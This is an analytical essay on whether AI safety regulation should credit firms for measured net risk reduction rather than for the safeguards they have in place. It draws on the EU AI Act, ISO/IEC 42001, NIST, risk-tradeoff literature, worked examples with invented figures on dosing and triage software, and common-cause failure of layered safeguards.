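# Whether AI regulation should reward net risk reduction rather than counting safeguards

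## Kinds of safety rule and the argument for rewarding results

Safety regulation rewards firms for being safe with benefits such as permission to sell, a certificate, a presumption in court, or fewer inspections. Regulators and standards bodies can base these rewards on the precautions a firm has taken or on how much harm its product does or is likely to do. Industries such as oil drilling and pipelines have argued over that choice for decades, and it now arises again in rules for artificial intelligence.

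Suppose two firms sell software that recommends drug doses to hospital doctors. Firm A can document twenty safeguards, including dose limits, pop-up warnings, an audit log, staff training and an ethics board. Firm B has eight. Over a year of comparable use, bad recommendations from Firm A's software seriously injure 30 patients in every 100,000, compared with 10 for Firm B's. An inspector would prefer Firm A if judging by safeguards but Firm B if judging by injuries. The choice looks easy because the injury figures are given. A real inspector often has to decide before either product goes on sale, with more documentation from one firm than the other and no injuries to count.

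A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a recommended dose ten times too high. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which is also how *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it. A tenfold overdose is worse than a duplicated prescription, but duplicates may pose the larger risk if they happen a thousand times as often. A safeguard, which ISO standards call a control, is any technical or organisational measure meant to lower a risk, so the dose limit and the training course both qualify. Residual risk is the risk from one hazard that remains after safeguards are in place, and overall residual risk is the risk that remains from all of the system's hazards after all its safeguards are in place. Credit is whatever a regime gives a firm for safety. A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before a product goes on sale, that it meets the legal requirements.

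Official texts use these words differently. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk in nearly the same way as the EU law, and defines residual risk as the risk left after treatment. Article 3 of the EU law does not define hazard or residual risk. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, whose wording the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces unchanged, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad. This definition covers a threat to the firm's own plans as well as an injury to a patient.

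### Three regimes for AI

The EU AI Act is binding law and requires a conformity assessment of each "high-risk" AI system. If the system passes, its provider affixes the CE mark to show that it meets the Act's requirements. According to Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover.

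ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary standard for how organisations manage their AI work. An accredited body audits a firm's policies, roles and processes and issues a certificate, which Dhiman notes typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. According to the standard's introduction, a conforming organisation can show evidence of its "responsibility and accountability".

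The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework is also voluntary, and no one certifies firms against it. It describes a practice in which an organisation governs, maps, measures and manages its AI risks. The resulting evidence is the organisation's own documentation.

So for Firm A, a CE mark would apply to the dosing software, and an ISO certificate would apply to how the firm runs itself.

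### A grid of safety rules

The terms for comparing such rules come from older fields and are muddled. The best attempt to clarify them is the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The US pipeline safety agency had asked the National Academies to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" safety rules. A fourteen-member committee, which included the law professor Cary Coglianese, took evidence from regulators, companies and labour unions in several countries. It found that people used both terms too loosely for the comparison to work, so it sorted rules by two questions instead.

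One way to classify safety rules is by whether they require a means or an end. A means-based rule requires a firm to do or install something, while an ends-based rule requires it to achieve or avoid some result. A single rule can do both, as when a regulator requires protective equipment (a means) that has passed a fire test (an end).

Rules also differ in how much of the problem they address. A micro rule deals with one component, or one step in the chain of causes that leads to harm, while a macro rule addresses the whole problem. American car regulation uses both. To reduce road deaths, the government issues hundreds of micro standards for separate parts of the problem, such as lighting, braking and stability. For fuel economy, it uses a macro rule that sets an average a carmaker's whole fleet must reach and leaves weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the carmaker.

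The two questions together define four types of rule. The table's industrial examples come from the committee, and its dosing-software examples apply the same classification to the two firms.

| | Means: what a firm must do | Ends: what a firm must achieve or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro:** one component or causal step | Install a particular type of valve. *Dosing software:* show a warning whenever a dose exceeds a set limit. | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level. *Dosing software:* catch 99 per cent of the overdoses in a standard test. |
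| **Macro:** the whole problem | Set up and carry out a safety management programme. *Dosing software:* analyse how the product could injure patients, and plan how to control each danger. | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. *Dosing software:* injure no patient, or pay for each injury. |

Macro-means rules are also called management-based rules, because they require a firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them, but let it choose the safeguards.

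The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the chapter that sets out the grid, also gives the usual arguments for and against each type. Micro-means rules are easy to check, because an inspector can see whether a required valve is installed. But they are far removed from the harm the regulator wants to prevent, and a firm that finds something better than the valve must still install the valve unless it can get a waiver. Micro-ends rules let the firm look for a cheaper or better method, but someone has to measure the result, and good measurement can be costly or unreliable. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019), a slide talk for the pipeline agency's advisory committees, added the danger of "teaching to the test" and noted that firms don't get the promised freedom if only one technique can meet the target.

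Regulators use macro-means rules when outcomes are hard to measure, or when dangers differ so much from site to site that no agency could list them all. These rules are weakest in oversight, because an agency may lack the expertise to judge a firm's plan or how well the firm carries it out. A small firm may also lack the staff to write a good plan. Macro-ends rules target harm directly, but they penalize firms only after it happens. Firms may also discount those penalties because they don't expect an accident, because bankruptcy would cap what they pay, or because they gain more by neglecting safety than they would pay in fines.

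The National Academies committee gave little weight to lists like this. It found that claims about the merits of each type were too often anecdotal and that systematic research was lacking. It also saw no reason to think that rules about means or rules about ends are inherently better at achieving a chosen reduction in risk. A regulator that wants to cut a risk by half can require the technology that experts expect to do it, or require the cut itself and let firms work out how. Because a means-based rule can aim at the same result, the case for rewarding results in AI regulation can't rest only on the fact that regulators care about results. It depends on how much regulators know about which safeguards work and how well anyone can measure the remaining risk.

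### What the common labels hide

Witnesses before the committee described the same rules as "risk-based", "goal-based", "principle-based", "management-based" and "performance-based". The last label caused the most confusion. Some people applied it to limits on emissions, which require a level of performance, while others, including the pipeline agency, applied it to rules that require a management programme. Many committee members had wrongly assumed that management rules were called performance-based because they required certain safety outcomes. These rules require a firm to study its risks and act on what it finds. They seldom require it to show that accidents have become rarer, which would be hard to show for catastrophic accidents that are already rare.

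"Prescriptive" is not much clearer. A duty to run a management system prescribes actions just as a duty to fit a valve does, and witnesses sometimes used the word for ends-based limits that only one technology could meet. The labels also imply a judgment, with "performance-based" suggesting approval and "prescriptive" disapproval. The committee suspected that a policy is more likely to be accepted if its sponsors call it performance-based. The public may then believe that regulators are holding firms to a safety record when they are holding them to a planning process.

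AI governance has the same problem. Dhiman describes the NIST framework as outcome-based rather than prescriptive. If "outcome" means a level of harm, the framework is instead a macro-means design on the committee's grid, because governing, mapping, measuring and managing are things an organisation does, and NIST expressly declines to prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a macro-means design. The committee classified only binding commands, so applying its grid to voluntary documents goes slightly beyond its original use. The AI Act contains duties of more than one type.

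The committee's map of common labels puts "outcome-based" regulation with macro-ends rules, next to liability for accidents, but it may not stay there in practice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that duties which look absolute become much less strict when the regulator publishes guidance on how to meet them. Firms then mainly have to design and run governance systems. Because these systems can reduce risk but never remove it, a regulator finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. The duty becomes something like due diligence, which requires more than reasonable care but less than achieving the outcome. In the grid's terms, a macro-ends rule has become a macro-means rule, even though its text hasn't changed.

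"Risk-based" regulation is not one of the four types of rule and is compatible with all of them. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, looked at European food safety law and Australian financial supervision and concluded that neither scholars nor officials agree on a definition. In practice, people use the term for any system in which risk analysis and risk categories inform the regulator's decisions, such as which firms to inspect, how strict to be, or which products to cover. The AI Act is risk-based in that it places heavier duties on some systems than on others. Dhiman reports the scholarly observation that this sorting depends mainly on whether a system's intended purpose appears on a list, and much less on any measured probability of harm. The sorting determines who carries the heavier duties, but not whether those duties should concern means or ends.

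Risk analysis also cannot choose a policy by itself. Coglianese showed this with a small made-up example in The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019). A regulator can deal with only one of four dangers, and knows all the numbers for certain:

| Option | Probability | Size of harm | Benefit of acting | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
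| B | 0.3 | $80 | $24 | $40 | −$16 |
| C | 0.5 | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 0.7 | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

The benefit of acting is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A regulator that targets the largest possible harm picks A, one that targets the largest risk picks C, and one that wants the most benefit for its money picks D. All three base their choice on risk and use the same numbers, but they apply different principles.

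### The argument in four premises

The proposal to credit firms for lower risk belongs in the macro-ends cell, since it concerns the harm from the whole system and leaves the method to the firm. Unlike a court deciding liability, which can wait for an injury, the regulator must estimate harm that has not happened yet, because firms want market access or a certificate beforehand. The fuel economy rule shows that a government can set a macro-ends target in advance, but fuel use is easy to measure.

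The quantity to estimate is the net risk reduction, which is the fall in the risk that the safeguards target, minus any risk that they create or increase, measured against a stated baseline. For the dosing software, the baseline could be how often doctors get doses wrong without it. "Net risk" means what remains after counting both effects.

1. Present AI regimes credit the presence of safeguards. This would be false if the main regimes already granted or refused credit according to how much risk a system poses.

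2. The presence or number of safeguards is a poor guide to net risk. Evidence that, among comparable systems, the ones with more safeguards reliably do less harm overall would refute it.

3. Net risk can be measured well enough to act on. This fails if competent assessors who examine the same systems cannot agree on which is safer, or if their estimates do not predict the harm that follows.

4. Crediting measured risk would make firms behave better than crediting safeguards does. This fails if firms learn to improve the measurement without improving the product, to the point where harm falls no further than it does under safeguard rules.

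The conclusion is that regulators and standards bodies should give credit for measured net risk reduction rather than for safeguards.

The opening premise holds if a firm's credit depends on having the required measures in place and the paperwork in order, even if inspectors don't literally count safeguards. A defender of present rules can accept that description and still reject the argument by saying that experts chose the required measures because they work. The dispute is then about how well the presence of safeguards indicates the level of risk.

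There is some tension between distrusting safeguards as a guide to risk and trusting measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across the many real uses of general-purpose AI, and wide variation in how much developers disclose about them. If so little is known about what safeguards achieve, an inspector learns little from a list of twenty. But anyone who tries to estimate a system's risk from its parts also needs to know what its safeguards achieve. The argument for rewarding results is therefore strongest where harm can be observed directly. A regulator can count injuries per 100,000 patients without knowing which of Firm B's eight safeguards prevented the rest. This approach doesn't work where harm is too rare to count.

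NIST lists further obstacles to measuring AI risk. Experts have reached no consensus on robust and verifiable methods, laboratory results may differ from results in use, and a human baseline is hard to set because AI systems do tasks differently from people. NIST also warns that people can game measurements, which affects both accuracy and how firms would respond to a reward. It concedes that using its framework will not by itself provide the right incentives, but this concerns one voluntary document and does not show that rewarding measured risk reduction would do better.

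If the criticism of counting safeguards is right but risk can't be measured as well as the argument assumes, the argument for rewarding net risk reduction fails, and management-based rules become the obvious alternative. Their defenders, as the National Academies committee explained, presume that steady attention to how an organisation works and to new dangers will make catastrophes less likely, even when no one can prove that it has. Regulators can also combine approaches. All the oil, gas and pipeline regimes that the committee studied used several types of rule, so a regulator could reward measured reductions in risk where the measurement is good and keep requiring particular safeguards elsewhere.

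The argument also assumes, without listing it as a premise, that the purpose of AI rules is to lower net risk. That is a value judgement of the kind Coglianese's four options leave open. The EU AI Act counts a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, alongside death and damage to property. Firm A's audit log may never prevent an injury, but a patient given the wrong dose might still have a good claim to know how it happened.

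## What net risk reduction means and which harms can be netted

A system's total risk is the sum, over all its hazards, of the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

A safeguard can change several of these terms at once. If ΔTR is the fall in the target risk, which the safeguard is meant to lower, and ΔCR is the rise in countervailing risk, which covers every risk the safeguard creates or increases, then:

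net risk reduction = ΔTR − ΔCR

A positive result means that the safeguard makes the system safer, and a negative result means that it makes the system more dangerous.

Lester Lave wrote about "risk-risk" choices in 1981, but the terms come from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995). Graham, Wiener and colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis collected case studies of protective policies that created new dangers. The cases ranged from recycling lead batteries to hormone treatment in menopause. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) gave the formula and compared regulators to doctors, whose treatments can injure patients as well as cure them ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical care). Wiener still thought it almost certain that American risk regulation had done more good than harm.

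Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, so multiplying them is a choice. Multiplication treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people as equal to one certain death, but many people would do more to avoid the possible catastrophe.

The formula also omits good side effects. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, objected that analysts who look for the bad side effects of a rule tend to ignore the good ones. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, reduced air pollution as intended, but they also reduced deaths from exhaust poisoning. An analyst who subtracts countervailing risks and never adds such windfalls will judge safeguards too harshly. The remedy is to compare the whole sum with and without the safeguard:

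net risk reduction = R(baseline) − R(with the safeguard)

This equals ΔTR − ΔCR when every side effect is bad, and it also counts the good ones.

American law already uses this reasoning in places. Since 1996 the Safe Drinking Water Act has let the Environmental Protection Agency depart from the strictest feasible limit on a contaminant if that limit would increase other health risks, and instead choose the standard that minimises overall risk. Rascoff and Revesz describe a 1999 case about ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet (UV) light. The agency had refused to consider whether less ozone would mean more skin cancer. A federal appeals court called it "bizarre" to read a health statute as making the agency consider only half of a substance's effects, and told it to consider both the harms and the benefits. But counting a countervailing risk need not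 overturn a safeguard, and the agency then proposed to keep its limit because it judged the lost UV protection negligible beside the other health benefits.

### A worked example: emergency triage

Suppose a hospital is considering AI software for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The AI Act lists triage as a high-risk use, and *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha and Yeung, 2025) reproduces the list. All the figures below are invented long-run rates of serious harm per 100,000 patients. In this example, every harm is equally severe and belongs to only one hazard, so no injury is counted twice.

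| Arrangement | Missed cases | Wrong routing | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | | | | 40 |
| AI | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| AI with a compulsory second human check | 18 | 6 | 9 | 33 |

The system might miss a case by ranking a patient having a heart attack as able to wait, or it might send a patient to the wrong department. Delay harms patients when they have to queue for a second nurse to confirm every ranking.

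The hospital adds the check to catch missed cases, and the number of patients seriously harmed by missed cases falls by 6 per 100,000, or a quarter. But delay now seriously harms 9 per 100,000, so the net risk reduction is 6 − 9 = −3, and three more patients are seriously harmed than before. Even so, the firm has one more safeguard on file and can truthfully report progress on the hazard it set out to control.

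The human check would do more good than harm in a hospital with enough staff to cut the harm from delay to 5, which would bring the total to 29. Wiener considers doing more good than harm a necessary test but too weak, because several options may pass it. Suppose nurses rechecked only the patients the software ranked as least urgent, leaving 20 harms from missed cases, 6 from wrong routing and 1 from delay. This selective check would catch fewer missed cases than the full check, but it would be the better policy because total harm would be 27.

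Wiener's rule is to choose the option with the largest net reduction in risk. This conflicts with "First, do no harm", which, taken literally, would forbid the selective check because its delay harms one patient. It also conflicts with ignoring side effects, which would lead a hospital to choose the full check even when delay harmed nine.

### Neighbouring terms

Several other measures can be mistaken for net risk reduction. The table shows each measure applied to the AI with the full second check. The rival product with 31 harms is also invented.

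| Term | What it measures | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction of one hazard | The fall in harm from a single source | Missed cases: 24 − 18 = 6 |
| Residual risk | The harm that one source still causes | Missed cases: 18 |
| Overall residual risk | The harm that remains from all sources | 33 |
| Net risk reduction | The change in all harm against a stated baseline | Against the AI alone: 30 − 33 = −3 |
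| Marginal risk | The harm added to what is already available elsewhere | Against a rival product with 31 harms: 33 − 31 = 2 |
| Benefit-risk balance | All harm weighed against all benefits, including those unrelated to safety | 33 harms against, say, the nursing hours saved |

Overall residual risk is the amount of risk that remains, whereas net risk reduction is a change in risk, so a rule that sets an acceptable level can give a different result from one that rewards improvement. If the acceptable level were 25 harms, the AI alone would fail, even though it causes ten fewer harms than the nurses.

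Marginal risk is a similar comparison, but it measures how much risk a product adds, relative to whatever else people can get. It often comes up in debates about how much an AI model that anyone can download helps an attacker who already has a search engine and other models. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer uses the others' products as the baseline, the total risk may keep rising even though each release adds little.

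### The choice of baseline

The full second check made the system worse than the software alone, but it is still better than nurses alone. It is better still compared with a hospital that treats people in order of arrival, if that practice causes 90 serious harms (another invented figure).

| Baseline | Harms under the baseline | Net reduction, AI alone | Net reduction, AI with full check |
|---|---|---|---|
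| No triage service | 90 | 60 | 57 |
| Nurses alone | 40 | 10 | 7 |
| Previous version (AI alone) | 30 | 0 | −3 |

In every row, the AI without the check results in three fewer harms than the AI with it, so a hospital choosing between the two designs can ignore the baseline. A regulator that gives credit for improvement has to consider the baseline, because it determines whether the version with the check earns a lot of credit, a little or none. A firm free to choose its own baseline would pick the one that let it advertise that its product prevents 63 per cent of serious harms.

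The right baseline is what would happen without the new software. In a city hospital with trained triage nurses, that is triage by the nurses alone. In a rural clinic with no triage at night, it may be treatment in order of arrival. For an update to software already in use, it is the previous version. But a regulator that gives credit for improvement on a previous version rewards firms that start with a worse product. A firm that cuts harms from 60 to 40 earns ten times as much credit as one that cuts them from 12 to 10, although its product still causes four times as many.

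Countervailing risks need a baseline too. Wiener gives the example of workers who may have accidents while cleaning up toxic waste. The countervailing risk is only the difference between that danger and the danger of the jobs they would otherwise do. Wiener also warns that a patient who gets worse after treatment may have been sicker to begin with. If a hospital used the triage software only on its busiest nights, anyone who compared it with nurses on quiet days would blame the software for problems caused by crowding.

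Analysts also have to decide how far to trace side effects. A compulsory check costs money that a hospital could have spent on beds, and fewer beds may mean more deaths. Wiener excludes such losses from countervailing risk because any spending can cause them, whereas countervailing risks come from the safeguard itself, even if it is free. Rascoff and Revesz see no clear distinction and count both. Side effects also have further effects, and Wiener concedes that no formula can determine where to stop, since analysts can't know whether the next effect is worth studying until they have studied it. A regime that rewarded net risk reduction would therefore have to list the harms that count, and it should do so before firms submit results and have a reason to prefer a list that suits them.

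### Benefits and the AI Act

Suppose triage software replaces nurses and causes 30 serious harms, where the old practice caused 40. The AI Act requires a provider to assess the risks that its own system can pose, which here are the 30 harms. The 40 harms avoided count, if at all, among the system's benefits. Regulators applying a law that does not weigh benefits would therefore have trouble recognising that the software has made patients safer.

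Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, criticises the AI Act in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for not weighing risks against benefits. He argues that people take risks for some benefit, so nobody can tell which risks are acceptable without considering what they stand to gain. He thinks this assessment should include the benefits lost when useful AI goes unused. EU rules for medical devices let a manufacturer accept a risk that the device's benefits outweigh. That rule could justify using an opaque neural network in medicine if it were more accurate than a transparent system. The AI Act applies to many of the same devices, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the Act allows the same trade-off.

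The Act does include benefits as one factor that the European Commission must consider when it adds uses to the high-risk list. Ebers wants benefits to be a separate criterion that officials weigh against the risks. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported the research, although the paper presents its views as the author's own.

A defender of the Act can reply that lawmakers have already weighed the benefits. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the high-risk category as covering uses whose benefits outweigh their risks with proper controls. Teichmann also reads the duty to reach an "acceptable" residual risk in light of an older safety principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a firm keeps reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. This reading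 brings benefits into the Act, but judging triage software as a category does not distinguish a product that outperforms nurses from one that does not.

The word "acceptable" may also leave room to consider benefits. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) criticised the draft law for requiring providers to reduce risk "as far as possible", arguing that this would be unworkable if regulators read it narrowly. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the paper proposed instead that any duty to make risks acceptable must depend on what is reasonable in all the circumstances. Lawmakers later dropped "as far as possible" without replacing it with a clear standard.

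Others object to letting providers do the weighing. Smuha and Yeung already question whether providers should decide which risks are acceptable, because the people who would suffer the harm may judge it very differently. A provider that could also count benefits would have more ways to reach a favourable answer. This is a good reason to have an independent assessor do the weighing, with benefits still included.

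The lack of a benefit test also helps some firms. Kaminski (2023) observes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation typically assumes a technology will be used despite its harms, and focuses on fixing it rather than on whether anyone should use it. A provider therefore does not have to show that its triage software is any better than nurses. Software that caused 45 serious harms could pass if the provider judged that acceptable, even though nurses alone would cause 40. Requiring a comparison with current practice would make the law stricter on poor products as well as more generous to good ones. This requirement would also be narrower than what Ebers asks for, because it would count the harm a system prevents but not convenience, profit or economic growth.

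### Who bears the harm

The triage sum was simple because all the patients faced the same kind of harm. Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether they resemble the target risk and whether they affect the same people. The table gives their names for the four resulting categories, with an example of each from Wiener or from Rascoff and Revesz.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
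|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | *Risk offset:* a ban on cyclamates, sweeteners linked to cancer, led consumers to saccharin, which scientists also linked to cancer | *Risk substitution:* less chlorine in drinking water may mean fewer cancers but more infections |
| **Different people** | *Risk transfer:* passenger airbags save adults and kill some children | *Risk transformation:* a toxic waste clean-up protects residents from disease and exposes workers to accidents |

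Netting is easiest for an offset, where the same people face more of one danger and less of another of the same kind. When the harms differ in kind, someone has to judge how bad each one is. Wiener cites survey research in which people preferred death from an acute injury to death from cancer by a factor of about two, even when both were equally likely. A severity score can reflect such a preference.

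A severity score does not help when the harm moves to different people. Wiener reports 1997 US government figures showing that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Both saved more lives than they took, by 1,481 and 132, but these net figures leave out who was harmed. A driver accepts a small danger in return for much larger protection, while the 32 children died from a device that mostly protected adults.

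Wiener hoped that invention would remove many such conflicts, for example through "smart" airbags that save more adults and kill fewer children. He called such options "risk-superior". They don't remove trade-offs permanently, but firms have little reason to look for them if regulators accept the first option that reduces net risk.

### The objection from fundamental rights

The AI Act protects health and safety as well as fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. Suppose the hospital divides its triage results by language, a ground on which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination. These figures are also invented.

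| Patients | Serious harms, nurses alone | Serious harms, AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 who speak the local language | 32 (40 per 100,000) | 18 (22.5 per 100,000) |
| 20,000 who need an interpreter | 8 (40 per 100,000) | 12 (60 per 100,000) |
| All 100,000 | 40 | 30 |

The software prevents 14 harms in the larger group and causes 4 more in the smaller one. The net risk reduction is still 10, so a regime based only on totals would reward the software. Yet patients who need an interpreter now face one and a half times their previous risk, and more than two and a half times the risk of other patients.

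Ebers, who wants the Act to weigh more benefits, doubts that this kind of weighing works for rights. Ebers follows Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who accept that rights violations differ in scale and culpability but deny that anyone can easily rank them from trivial to serious. In Ebers's view, an act is either lawful or unlawful. Risk analysis also tends to focus on the average citizen, so it can disregard an immense harm to one person if society as a whole gains. If the extra harm to patients who need an interpreter is unlawful discrimination, the 14 harms prevented elsewhere do not make it lawful.

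Other scholars trace the problem to the type of law the EU chose. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that product safety law and fundamental rights law have different structures, and that a law combining them can fail if it ignores the difference. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights", and recommends reading the Act that way. Kaminski (2026) examines the consequences of legally treating AI systems as products instead of as bureaucratic processes.

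That last difference matters for decisions about individuals. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), singles out decisions on who receives public benefits or asylum as areas where AI can profoundly affect rights. Suppose an office wrongly refuses someone asylum because its software relies on a stereotype about their nationality. A manufacturer can reasonably cite its average fault rate, but the office owes each applicant a fair decision, so it cannot answer the complaint by showing that it now makes fewer mistakes with other people.

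Harms to rights are also difficult to measure. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* (2024) contrasts the Act with EU toy safety rules, which set physical and chemical limits that a laboratory can test. The AI Act has almost no such numbers, because rights are hard or impossible to quantify. StandICT.eu, which covers European standards work, notes that many methods exist for deciding how much remaining health and safety risk is acceptable, but that methods are lacking for other risks. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable bias or intrusion on privacy, and leaves much of that choice to developers, standards bodies and regulators. Kaminski (2023) warns that risk regulation tends to hide harms that are hard to count and people who are already marginalised. A net figure could make this worse, because a reader who sees only the total of 30 cannot tell that one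 group's risk has risen.

European courts do weigh rights against other interests. Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights if they are proportionate, necessary for a legitimate aim, and leave the essence of the right intact. Courts therefore also ask whether a limit was necessary, and a net reduction in risk does not show that it was.

In the triage example, the hospital could do better by using the software only for patients who speak the local language and leaving the others to nurses. The total would then be 18 + 8 = 26 harms, which is lower than with the software for everyone, and neither group would be worse off than before. Protecting the patients who speak the local language therefore doesn't require putting those who need an interpreter in more danger. Separating the queue by language might raise equality problems, so it would be better for the firm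 to fix the software.

### Separate accounts, limits and weights

Supporters of net risk reduction can respond by keeping separate accounts for different harms. The hospital would report injuries for each language group, and it would record privacy breaches and refusals to explain a decision in separate accounts. It would add up harms within an account but never across accounts. A system that improves every account is better. When accounts conflict, someone still has to choose, but the public can see what that person gave up. Wiener thinks these choices are unavoidable, because "not to compare is to compare arbitrarily". That is a fair answer to anyone who hopes to avoid comparison, but it does not show that all harms belong in a single sum.

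Regulators can also set limits that apply no matter how much a system reduces other harms. The AI Act already does this with its prohibited practices, such as social scoring, although Teichmann notes that the ban on live biometric identification by police in public places has narrow exceptions. For triage, regulators might require that no group face a higher risk than it did under nurses alone. The AI alone would fail because one group's rate rose from 40 to 60, but an arrangement that sends those patients to nurses would pass. If no such alternative existed, the limit would avoid 4 harms by rejecting a system that prevents 14. Some people will consider that too great a sacrifice, and others will think that having a right means accepting it.

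A limit based on the previous risk also misses some discrimination. Suppose that better software reduced harm to 22.5 per 100,000 for patients who speak the local language and to 35 for those who need an interpreter. The overall rate would be 25, and everyone would be safer than with nurses alone. But equal treatment depends on how people are treated relative to one another, so a regulator would also need to limit the gap between groups or require a justification for it.

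The remaining option is to give extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. In the original example, the larger group avoids 14 harms and the smaller one suffers 4 more, so the system no longer has a net benefit if a harm to the smaller group counts more than 3.5 times as much as one to the larger group. Weights have some empirical support, because countervailing risks do not fall at random. Wiener cites a study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State that found higher rates of injury from medical care among older patients, people without insurance, and patients at hospitals in poor minority neighbourhoods. Wiener also argues that regulators tend to neglect people with little political voice.

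But there is no obvious way to decide whether the weight should be 2 or 5, and a firm would argue for whichever figure let its product pass. Weights also don't answer the objection from rights, since they only increase how much safer one group must become to offset making another less safe. Weights are more useful for choosing among systems that all stay within the limits. A regime could rule out any system that crosses a limit, compare the rest by net harm to health, and report effects on rights separately.

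All of this requires the hospital to record harm by group. The total of 30 came from 100,000 patients, but the rate for people who need an interpreter came from only 20,000. Smaller groups would give the hospital even less evidence, which makes their risk the hardest to estimate, and an average is also most likely to hide harm to them.

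## Why adding a safeguard may not reduce risk

The compulsory human check in the triage example left patients worse off, but the example's figures were invented. The argument's second premise, that the presence or number of safeguards is a poor guide to net risk, depends on whether real safeguards behave this way. A new safeguard may fail in the same situations as the old ones, create new hazards, lead people to take more risk, or take up time without affecting safety.

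### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth means using several safeguards, or layers, against the same danger. Suppose the dosing software has three layers, and each misses 10 per cent of dangerous prescriptions. If the layers fail independently, all three miss the same dangerous prescription 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends this to ten layers, which would all fail together once in ten billion cases. But if the same conditions defeated all ten, they would fail together once in ten cases, and adding nine layers to the first would not have reduced the risk.

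Most real systems fall somewhere between having safeguards that fail independently and having safeguards that always fail together. A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. If a clerk enters a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, every safeguard that reads the patient's record will miscalculate the safe dose.

Reliability engineers often model this with the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), this model, due to Fleming, is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Engineers usually apply it to failure rates, but the same reasoning works for missed cases. If each of n layers misses a share q of dangerous cases, then approximately:

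share missed by all layers = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose three layers of safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases, and a fifth of each layer's misses share one cause. That cause defeats all three layers in 2 per cent of cases, and each layer independently misses another 8 per cent. Together the layers miss 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05 per cent, which is about twenty times the 0.1 per cent they would miss if all their failures were independent.

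| Layers | Independent (β = 0) | β = 5% | β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 2.00% |

When β is 20 per cent, a fourth layer barely reduces the chance that all layers fail, and no number of similar layers can bring that chance below 2 per cent. Halving β would lower it to about 1.07 per cent with three layers. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives typical beta factors of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment and treats 20 per cent as a "poorly separated" case.

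The formula assumes that every new layer shares the old weakness, but a different kind of layer might not. A nurse who weighs the patient again would notice the wrong weight. If the nurse's check also missed 10 per cent of dangerous cases, but its misses were independent of the software's, the total missed would fall from 2.05 to about 0.2 per cent. The nurse's check and a fourth software layer would each add one safeguard to the firm's list.

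To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know β, which is hard to find out. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally have a lot of information about how often a component fails, but very little about how often components fail together. This gap matters because, according to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, a higher potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the risk from a deficiency at a plant.

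### What is known about AI safeguards

AI developers also rely on layers of safeguards, usually without measuring how much the layers overlap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that, for generative systems, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

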